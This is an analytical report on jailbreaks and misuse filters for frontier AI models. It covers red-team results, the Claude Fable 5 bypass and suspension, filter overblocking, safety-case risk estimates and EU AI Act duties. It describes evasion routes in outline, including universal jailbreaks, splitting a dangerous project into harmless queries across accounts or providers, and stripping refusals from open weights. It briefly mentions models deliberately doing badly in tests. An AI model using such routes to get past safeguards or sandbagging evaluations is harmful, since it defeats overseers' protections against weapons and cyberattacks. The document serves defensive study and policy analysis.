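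Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of testing the final system, and the single serious weakness took 30 hours to find. The bounty for the first cascade also ended without a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to every question. However, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Even when nobody wins a bounty, people with more time or better tools may still succeed.

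### Hours of expert effort

The UK's AISI attacks many companies' models and measures how long its experts take to succeed. By December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of similarly capable models without safeguards.

AISI compared how well two leading systems, released six months apart, resisted requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the first system. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. A group that can recruit such an expert could still break the second system in about a working day, although a real attacker would risk being banned in that time.

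Protection is much weaker outside biology. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies have concentrated their extra filters on biology, which may also be easier to filter because few people need the most dangerous information for legitimate work. Protection also varies within a single type of misuse. AISI found that some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

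Defences vary just as widely between companies. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to break. AISI attributes most of this difference to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which products it applies them to. In a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance, so more capable models were not reliably safer. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to Davies, because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals and run it without filters.

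AISI thinks strong safeguards are still useful because they give defenders time to prepare. The cost of building a model with a given capability tends to fall quickly, so people will eventually be able to get that capability without safeguards. If the first and most popular models are well protected, defenders can use the time before then to, for example, fix software or strengthen public health systems.

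The December figures are a year old, and attackers and defenders have both improved since. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Attackers can therefore replace some expert labour with computing, which makes expert hours a less reliable measure. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

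Other outside researchers use software to test many more requests. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence reports hundreds of thousands of automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, covering 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An earlier version of the study, on the first two models, found that they resisted most attacks but remained more vulnerable than average success rates suggest. That version counted an attack as successful if a majority of three judge models agreed that it was, while the later version required at least four out of five. The success rate in such a test therefore depends on the strictness of the judges as well as the strength of the filters.

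### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and within a few days the company, outside testers and the public had produced evidence about its filters. Fable 5 was the first model in Anthropic's most powerful class to be available to everyone, and it came with new filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter flags a request, a weaker model answers instead and the user receives a notice.

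Before the launch, a bug bounty had run for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. An outside partner tried single harmful requests related to cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic said the testing took thousands of hours in total, including work by the US government and AISI. But it also disclosed that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. AISI's progress is arguably more informative than the bounty's failure to produce a universal jailbreak, because a real attacker may also be more skilled than the average bounty participant.

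Shortly after Fable 5 launched, an AI hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic did not consider this a real jailbreak. Amazon researchers then found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model for more than two weeks.

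Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the Amazon finding was minor because weaker models, including competitors', could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says researchers at CAISSI (then called CAISI), the US Commerce Department centre that tests advanced models, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

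These disputes arose partly because nobody had agreed on what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with several partners. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. For example, a jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but would score zero today because every security scanner detects it. The scale would make claims easier to compare, but a company that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to grade them leniently. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for the later Fable 5.1, which leaves open whether anyone has found a less severe one.

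Company studies, outside tests and public challenges have different strengths. Only the company can measure refusals across its real traffic or test several versions of a filter under similar conditions, but it also chooses the questions, the scoring and what to publish. AISI can compare companies and has no product to sell, but its December report doesn't name the systems in its main comparisons, so customers can't use them to choose a safer one. A public challenge attracts people whom neither the company nor AISI would have thought to hire. One verified success proves that a weakness exists, but a lack of successes proves much less, since the best attackers may not have entered or may prefer to keep what they find to themselves.

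### Work blocked by mistake and work blocked on purpose

At launch, Fable 5's filters switched users to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. The second Constitutional Classifiers study found a refusal rate of 0.05%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the study counted individual queries and covered only weapons. If a session contained 20 queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 1% of sessions would contain a refusal. Fable 5's rate may therefore have been several times as high, although being switched to a weaker model is less frustrating than getting no answer.

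Filters hinder legitimate work mostly in particular professions. For the launch, Anthropic deliberately sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026) collected similar complaints from security specialists. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force had a conversation cut short with a notice that the message concerned cybersecurity or biology. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, found that a request to write secure code could trigger the filter, as if it depended on keywords. Suiche still preferred filters that start out too strict to ones that start out too loose.

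Anthropic later rewrote the biology constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People should now have far less trouble with questions about symptoms or laboratory results, and doctors can get more help with clinical work. As of August, the filters still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. A filter that blocks work on toxins would also block some useful drug research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

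Changes to filters sometimes increase false positives. The classifier that Anthropic added in response to the Amazon finding flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but its filters are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

False positive rates also leave out legitimate work that a filter blocks as intended. In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four classes:

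| Class | Example | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging or analysing logs | Allow |

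Blocking a penetration tester who has a signed contract stops legal and useful work, but it isn't a false positive if that term covers only blocks the filter's designers didn't intend. Anthropic explains that whether a test is legitimate or criminal often depends on who is doing it and with what permission, which the filter can't determine. Researchers who count only false positives will therefore underestimate how much the filter hinders legitimate users.

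Programmes for vetted users, such as those listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, recover some of this lost work, but they help established organisations more than students or independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them. Users outside these programmes lose much of what makes the newest model better in these fields. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that, with the filters on, Fable 5 performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the older Opus 4.8. This suggests that the filters work against ordinary requests but also limit what harmless users can do.

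### Languages and dialects

An average refusal rate can also hide poor performance in particular languages. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of a chatbot's exchanges are in a language its filter handles badly. If the filter wrongly refuses 1% of those exchanges and 0.03% of the others, the overall rate is just under 0.05%, about the same as for Anthropic's final system. But people writing in that language would be wrongly refused about 33 times as often as everyone else.

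Sharma and colleagues tried to reduce such gaps between languages by translating training examples. Their main refusal rates, like those of Cunningham and colleagues, are averages over all traffic, so readers can't tell from them whether the filters work equally well for speakers of different languages. Providers could measure and report refusals and misses separately for each language, using enough examples written by native speakers rather than translated from English.

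A filter can miss harmful content as well as block harmless content. AISI points out that a small monitoring model may not handle every language that the main model does. An unchanged filter can therefore become weaker relative to the main model as that model improves, even in a language the filter used to handle adequately.

Dialect is a bigger problem for filters that detect threats, insults or signs of self-harm than for weapons filters. The names of laboratory equipment vary little between dialects, but "I'm dead" can be a cry for help or a teenager's way of saying something is funny. A classifier trained mostly on formal English has few examples to learn the difference from.

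### Projects split into harmless parts

The filters in Anthropic's two studies screen for exchanges that contain dangerous information. This works best when one exchange reveals the harm, such as a request for a complete weapon recipe. The answer is dangerous whoever receives it, and blocking it prevents at least part of the harm.

Filters work less well when someone divides a project into questions that are each harmless. Suppose that 10,000 students and one attacker ask the same question about growing cells. Their messages are identical, so no classifier that reads only the message can separate them, even with better training data. The filter must either block all 10,001 people or let the attacker through.

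Reading a whole conversation helps if the attacker asks everything in it. Otherwise, the provider has to look for patterns across an account's conversations. Suppose a dangerous project requires answers to four questions, and 1% of a service's one million biology users ask each of them in a given year for good reasons. Ten thousand people ask each question, which is far too many to investigate. But if the questions were unrelated, the expected number of harmless users asking all four would be only 0.01 (1,000,000 × 0.01⁴), so an account that asked all four would stand out.

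In practice, the four questions would be related, because they belong to the same area of biology. Perhaps 200 vaccine researchers would ask all four as part of their jobs. Account-level monitoring would then flag 201 people rather than one, which is still few enough for specialists to review. The provider also has to know which four questions to look for. It can draw them from the scenarios it wrote for its predeployment risk assessment, but an attacker may choose a route that those scenarios don't include.

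Account-level monitoring can be useful even if it doesn't stop the first successful answer. Anthropic aims to make remaining jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale. But it deletes nearly all the data it keeps for this purpose after 30 days. If an attacker works on a project for three months, the earliest questions will usually be deleted before the last ones arrive. An attacker can also divide the work between several companies so that none has all the questions, or use an open-weight model for the parts most likely to attract attention.

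### Agents that act over many steps

An agent breaking into a network may take hundreds of steps, such as listing files, reading settings and trying a login, that a system administrator also takes every day. The filter has to classify the sequence by its purpose, but the sequence may not show the most important fact, which is whether the network's owner has given permission.

A long task gives a filter more chances to catch an attack. If an attack had 50 recognisably suspicious steps and the filter had an independent 5% chance of catching each one, it would catch at least one of them 92% of the time. But the extra chances help little if each step looks like ordinary maintenance, because the filter then can't distinguish an attacker from an administrator. Catching an agent late also achieves less than withholding the end of a recipe, because the agent has already carried out its earlier steps,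 while a recipe may be useless without its last paragraph.

There is less evidence for filters on agents than for filters on chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot with preset questions and left open how well their classifiers would work elsewhere. Anthropic ran an automated attacker against Fable 5 for up to 400 turns on short, mostly simple hacking tasks, and the model resisted it better than the company's earlier public models did. By the launch, Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks of the finished product on more complex and realistic tasks, and outside red teams had found no universal jailbreaks for long agent tasks. Those tests covered only the weeks around the launch, but users can keep connecting an agent to new tools and accounts.

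Limits on what an agent can access or do can prevent some harm that filters can't. A company can give an agent access to one folder instead of its whole network, or require a person to approve any deletion. These limits apply even if every step looks harmless. They protect the company that sets them, but they don't stop an attacker from using an agent on their own computer to target someone else's.

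## When are filters strong enough to justify a release?

A developer that wants to release a dangerous model behind filters has to argue three things: the model has a dangerous capability, the safeguards make harmful use of it less likely, and the residual risk is acceptable. For a weak model, low scores on well-run capability tests can be enough to justify release. Once the developer concedes that the model has a dangerous capability, or can't rule it out, the case for release depends on the safeguards.

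In the invented example, the model would add four harms a year without safeguards, and the company would tolerate one. Suppose filters stop 95% of the attempts that would have succeeded because of the model. If each of these attempts has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the remaining risk is 0.2 harms a year (4 × 0.05), or one every five years, which is low enough for the company to release the model.

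Now suppose half of the attempts use the same working universal jailbreak. The filters stop none of these, so they add two harms a year. The filters still stop 95% of the other half, which adds 0.1:

(2 × 1) + (2 × 0.05) = 2.1

The residual risk is now more than ten times as high and well over the company's limit, even though the filters work as well as before against everyone without the jailbreak.

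### Why average blocking rates can mislead

Suppose a red team sends 1,000 harmful prompts and 50 get through. These could be 50 lucky wordings that rarely work twice, or 50 uses of one method that works every time. The blocking rate is 95% either way, but in the second case anyone who learns the method can get past the filters at will. A developer therefore needs to know what the successful attacks have in common as well as how many there were.

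It also matters whether the developer counts blocked prompts or whole attempts at causing harm. If filters block someone's first 19 prompts but not the twentieth, they have blocked 95% of the prompts, and the person still gets the answer they wanted. The 95% in the example refers to whole attempts, which is a much harder standard for filters to meet than blocking 95% of prompts.

Attackers also copy each other's successful methods. If someone publishes a jailbreak, the share of attackers using it could rise from zero to half within days, and a blocking rate measured before the release would then be a poor guide to how many attempts the filters block. The damage would depend on how soon the developer finds and fixes the problem. The table shows the expected harms in the example if half of the attempts use the jailbreak until it is fixed.

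| How long the jailbreak works in a year | Expected harms added that year |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.2 |
| One week | 0.24 |
| One month | 0.36 |
| Six months | 1.15 |
| All year | 2.1 |

The company would stay within its limit if it fixed the jailbreak within about five months. That period starts when attackers begin using the jailbreak, which may be long before the company hears of it. A fix also can't take back answers that people have already copied, so it can stop a novice who still needs months of help with failed experiments, but not an attacker who already has the one piece of code they needed.

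### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power have long used them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The safety case's main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk above a set threshold. The table simplifies the supporting claims and adds a way each could fail.

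| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of capability tests | The model also helps skilled attackers, or there is a route that nobody listed |
| Real attackers will find the safeguards at least as hard to beat as the red team did | A skilled, well-paid red team with the same resources as attackers | Someone outside the red team finds a better method and shares it |
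| The risk estimate errs on the high side | Expert estimates and a mathematical model | The experts guess wrong |
| The developer will fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if risk is rising towards the threshold | Written policies | The developer doesn't notice, or puts off a costly decision |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written policies, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to remove them | Someone steals the model, or the company loosens the filters |

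The red team's main result is a curve showing how many harmful requests each member gets answered after a given number of hours. Actual bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer instead tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. Clymer and colleagues also specify that red-teamers should have no financial interest, such as company shares, that might discourage them from finding faults.

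The developer then converts the hours into an estimate of harm. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t. The developer calculates R with the guarded model and again with no model, and the difference is the risk the release adds.

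In the calculation, safeguards count as a delay. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 200 requests and can use ten answers a day. Without safeguards, that takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days in total, the attacker needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. The risk falls because fewer people will persist for 80 days than for 20.

A universal jailbreak removes most of this delay. AISI's experts needed roughly seven hours to find one for the better of the two systems they compared. An attacker who takes that long is delayed by about seven hours in total, whether they have two requests or 200. Someone who copies the jailbreak from a website may be delayed by a few minutes.

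Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of such a jailbreak. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need a long time to finish a project even with an unguarded model. A developer that responded within a month would be fast enough. But they chose the one-month response time arbitrarily, describe the simulation's parameters as highly uncertain, and assume that the jailbreak doesn't attract additional attackers. They also say that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

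The weakest claim is usually the one about the red team. Clymer and colleagues compare a paid specialist with a typical novice, and the specialist is almost certainly better at beating filters. But a novice can copy a method from the most skilled of the thousands of people who attack a popular model. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside Anthropic's bug bounty found universal jailbreaks for a system that had held up in the bounty. The imaginary developer tries to deal with this by continuing to red-team after release, buying jailbreaks on black markets and retraining its safeguards every 24 hours. These measures make the case more convincing, but it relies on quick repair at least as much as on the tests before release.

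### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic had to make such a decision in May 2025. At the time, its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, or ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Clymer and colleagues quote a passage from that February in which the company wrote that there was "a substantial probability" that its next model would need these protections.

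Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it released that model, Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out. The protections included real-time classifiers that checked exchanges for help with these weapons, and stronger security against theft of the model's parameters. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT agent two months later.

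Switching the filters on before the evidence was conclusive was cautious, and most users gave up little because the filters covered only a narrow range of subjects. A company can justify using filters by assuming that its model is dangerous, but it needs some estimate of the danger to decide whether they are strong enough. If the unguarded model in the example added 40 harms a year rather than four, filters that stopped 95% of them would leave two. The company would need to stop 97.5% to stay within its limit of one.

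### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient for its most powerful class of models to releasing a public version in less than three months. When it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic described its improved safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

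The first serious test of its ability to respond came three days later, when the Amazon researchers' bypass led to export controls. Anthropic suspended the model and restored it on July 1 with a new classifier, 19 days after the order. This was within the month that the imaginary developer allows itself. Nobody could use the bypass while the model was suspended.

The episode is weaker evidence about how Anthropic would handle a dangerous jailbreak on its own. Researchers found the bypass, rather than criminals with a reason to keep it secret, and the suspension followed a government order. Anthropic also considered the bypass minor. It has since promised to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock, and to begin deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

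### One model in two versions

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic states on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that people could misuse the model's capabilities to create wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous biological weapons, and that Fable has safeguards for this reason.

In most of Anthropic's applications, Fable 5.2's filters send flagged cybersecurity questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5. Businesses that use the model through its API have to set up this fallback themselves. An attacker whose question triggers the filter still gets whatever help the fallback model will give, so the fallback is safe only if that model is too weak to be dangerous or is well enough protected.

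The filters seem to reduce performance only slightly on general scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. But these scores are averages over many fields, so the loss could be much larger for people who work mainly in biology or security.

The two versions, Fable and Mythos, need separate estimates of residual risk because they have different safeguards and users. Anyone who pays can use Fable, so its safety depends mostly on the filters, while the safety of Mythos, which has weaker filters, depends much more on who the users are. The estimates also need updating when the filters change, as they did with Fable 5.1, when Anthropic began allowing users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

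### Vetted access

Vetting gives a company information that a filter lacks, such as whether a penetration tester has a client's permission. Anthropic said in its explanation of Fable 5's filters that it expected to block penetration testing "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity now gives approved teams advanced capabilities on Mythos 5.2 and on less powerful models such as Claude Opus 5.5. If the people with the best reasons for risky requests can get help through the programme, Anthropic can keep Fable's filters strict without stopping their work. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the US government put such users first during the June suspension, approving Mythos 5 for organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure before lifting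 the controls on either model.

The new risk is that an attacker gets vetted access. Suppose 5% of the attackers in the example get it and so face no effective filters. They would add 0.2 harms a year (4 × 0.05), and the other 95%, who still face the filters, would add 0.19 (3.8 × 0.05). The total of 0.39 is nearly twice the residual risk without a vetted programme. If the filters are good, even a small error rate in vetting can therefore cause as much harm as the attacks the filters miss.

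Attackers who get in this way are also likely to be among the more capable. A foreign intelligence service could set up a plausible security firm, recruit an employee at a real one or steal a password. Checking an organisation's credentials once does not show who is using its account six months later. Anthropic had a related problem in June, when the government's order required it to exclude foreign nationals. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended everyone's access.

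Monitoring can catch some of what vetting misses, but it has gaps too. Anthropic is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as an alternative to keeping customers' data for 30 days. Like OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, it would monitor exchanges while they remain on a customer's own infrastructure. Until it is available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero data retention and add the monitoring later. These customers are probably low-risk, but a safety case that relies on detecting suspicious patterns across many exchanges shouldn't assume that their exchanges are covered in the meantime.

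### Models that anyone can download

Filters don't justify releasing an open-weight model, because users can run it without them and train away its refusals. Even if the filters stop 95% of attempts on a hosted service, they stop almost none when an attacker runs the model on their own computer, so the residual risk in the example returns to four harms a year.

The developer therefore has to show that the model is acceptably safe even after attackers have modified it. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned (further trained) the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for High capability in either field. This is a much better test of an open-weight model than checking whether the original refuses harmful requests, although attackers may later find better training methods.

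Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They used a filter cascade much like those that check chatbot conversations, first flagging suspicious documents with a word list and then using a classifier to choose which of these to remove.

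The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text related to biological threats. The models were still resistant after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after the main training had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities.

This makes data filtering far more durable than refusal training, but the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. An attacker could supply it through scientific papers or a search tool. The models were also small by current standards, and a more capable one might work out some of what was filtered out of its training data. Cybersecurity knowledge would be harder to filter than biology, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

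Some people defend open-weight releases by arguing that the models also help society withstand attacks, for example by helping defenders find and fix software flaws. Clymer and colleagues leave this argument out of their safety case, but they explain that their calculation could account for such defences by lowering either an attacker's chance of success or the damage from a successful attack. These defences may come too late, because attackers can use a new model on the day of its release, while hospitals and water companies may take months to install fixes.

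### Whether to rely on filters

The best reason to rely on filters is that withholding a model deprives programmers, scientists and defenders of a useful tool, and may not hinder attackers much if they can get similar help elsewhere. In the example, the filters prevent 3.8 of the four added harms a year, while nearly all other users keep the benefits. A provider that hosts its own model can also learn from attacks, strengthen the filters and, if necessary, shut off access.

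But a developer that releases a model behind filters is betting that they will keep working as people it doesn't know devise new attacks. A model's capabilities change little unless someone retrains it or gives it new tools, but one published jailbreak can suddenly make its filters nearly useless. Even a small residual risk can be unacceptable when the harm is severe enough. In the earlier hypothetical example, rare disasters raised the average to about 1,010 deaths per successful attack, so even 0.2 successes a year would mean about 200 expected deaths a year. The company that decides whether this risk is acceptable also earns money from the release, while most of the people at risk have no say.

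The case for relying on filters is strongest when the harm requires a long project and many answers from the model, such as a novice's attempt to make a biological weapon, because the developer has time to notice and respond. It is much weaker when one answer can be enough and the damage follows within days, as with an exploit for a widely used program. For such capabilities, a developer has better reason to limit access to vetted users until defenders have had time to fix the software they depend on.

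## What does EU law require, and what does signing the voluntary Code add?

Unlike a drug, a general-purpose AI model doesn't need an authority's approval before it goes on sale in the EU. But the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks of those models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that don't. The Code sets out one detailed way to meet these requirements.

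### When a model counts as having systemic risk

The strictest duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's published text with amendments up to July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also add a model whose capabilities or impact it judges to be equivalent.

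Comparing capabilities is difficult, so there is a shortcut. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic), the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

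operations, which is just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would be just over.

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to *Art. 52 AI Act*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of that article. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notification can be due well before a model is finished. The provider can contest the classification, but its arguments have to be based on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

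The threshold measures the computing used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, many of them far from the most advanced. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better measure. The Commission can do so, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026. The threshold can also miss dangerous models, because better training methods can produce them with less computing. The Commission would then have to notice such a model and classify it by decision.

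### The four legal duties

The provider of a model with systemic risk has four duties under *Article 55*:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
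- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

The article sets no pass mark, lists no safeguards, and doesn't mention filters. It also doesn't specify when the evaluation must take place. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### From a framework to a decision

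The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns the four duties into ten commitments, most of them with deadlines. The first row of the table is the legal duty to notify, and the other rows come from the Code.

| What the provider does | When |
|---|---|
| Notifies the Commission that a model meets the condition for systemic risk | Within two weeks of meeting it or learning that it will |
| Approves its safety framework | Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release |
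| Completes a full risk assessment | Before release |
| Gives the AI Office a Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report |
| Updates the Model Report | At least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Reports a serious incident | Two to 15 days after learning that its model was involved |

The framework is much like the frontier safety frameworks that companies already publish, but signatories have to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, record the reason for every change and review the framework at least once a year. They also have to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached.

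Signatories then identify the risks of each model. They must always consider four, and can add others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Manipulation isn't among the main risk categories in Anthropic's or OpenAI's own framework, so signing the Code added a risk to both companies' lists.

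For each risk, the provider writes scenarios, runs evaluations and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", so a signatory can follow the Code without producing a figure like the four added harms a year in the invented example.

The rules on testing are more demanding. Under Appendix 3, testers should match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the scenario and guard against models that deliberately do badly. The appendix gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most evaluations. METR had ten to test Claude Opus 5.5, and SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra about 16 business days before release. The models' developers did not necessarily break the Code, because the 20 days are not a fixed rule and other testers may have had longer, but outside evaluators seem to be getting less time than the drafters had in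 mind.

The provider then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and justify that the way it uses them keeps the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin that allows for tests that underestimated the model, later gains in capability and people getting around the safeguards.

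In the invented example, a signatory couldn't rely only on the low figure that assumes its filters work as measured. It would also have to allow for a jailbreak that many attackers share. If it couldn't show that it could repair its filters in time, it would have to strengthen them or restrict access.

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may proceed with a model's development, internal use or release only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it as necessary, and then repeat the assessment. The rule's weakness is that the company decides what counts as acceptable. The AI Office can challenge the company's justification, but the Code sets no maximum level of risk to check it against.

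### Where filters fit

Measure 5.1 of the Code lists "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" as one of eight examples of safety mitigations, but the Code does not require signatories to use a filter. Other examples include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, and giving access only to vetted users.

Signatories must provide appropriate mitigations, which includes making them "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" from jailbreaks or further training. They must also take into account how they release the model. A company that gives a model only to a few vetted laboratories might not need a filter. A company that runs a filter could still fall short, for instance if a publicly known jailbreak gets past the filter or if the company relies on it to protect an open-weight model.

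Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires more thorough testing of a safeguard the more the release decision depends on it. If a model would be too dangerous to release without its filters, the provider has to test those filters especially thoroughly. The Code doesn't specify how robust they must be, and it sets no minimum blocking rate or number of red-teaming hours. The provider also has to compare, in its Model Report, the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the model at its most capable. This would show the AI Office how much the case for release depends on the safeguards.

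The Code gives much less attention to overblocking. Its introductory recitals recognise the value of methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's usefulness for medicine, but signatories don't commit to any limit on false positives, so a provider could block all of virology and still meet Measure 5.1.

EU law comes closer to requiring filters for sexual content. Amendments passed in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), ban AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies if a system is built for this purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it. The rules apply from December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing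 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They bind whoever supplies the system, regardless of how much computing was used to train its model or whether the supplier has signed a code. The supplier still chooses which safeguards to use.

### The Model Report and outside evaluators

In the Model Report, the signatory explains to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable. The report must include the evaluation results, the safety margin, the limits of the safeguards and the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. If the signatory later makes a change that seriously weakens the argument, such as connecting the model to powerful new tools, it must redo the assessment and update the report before offering the changed model. Loosening a filter could also weaken the argument enough to require this.

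The AI Office might not see the report until the day of release. If it considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send an interim report first and the full version up to 15 business days later. By then, people could have been using the model for three weeks, so the report is mainly a basis for later supervision. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

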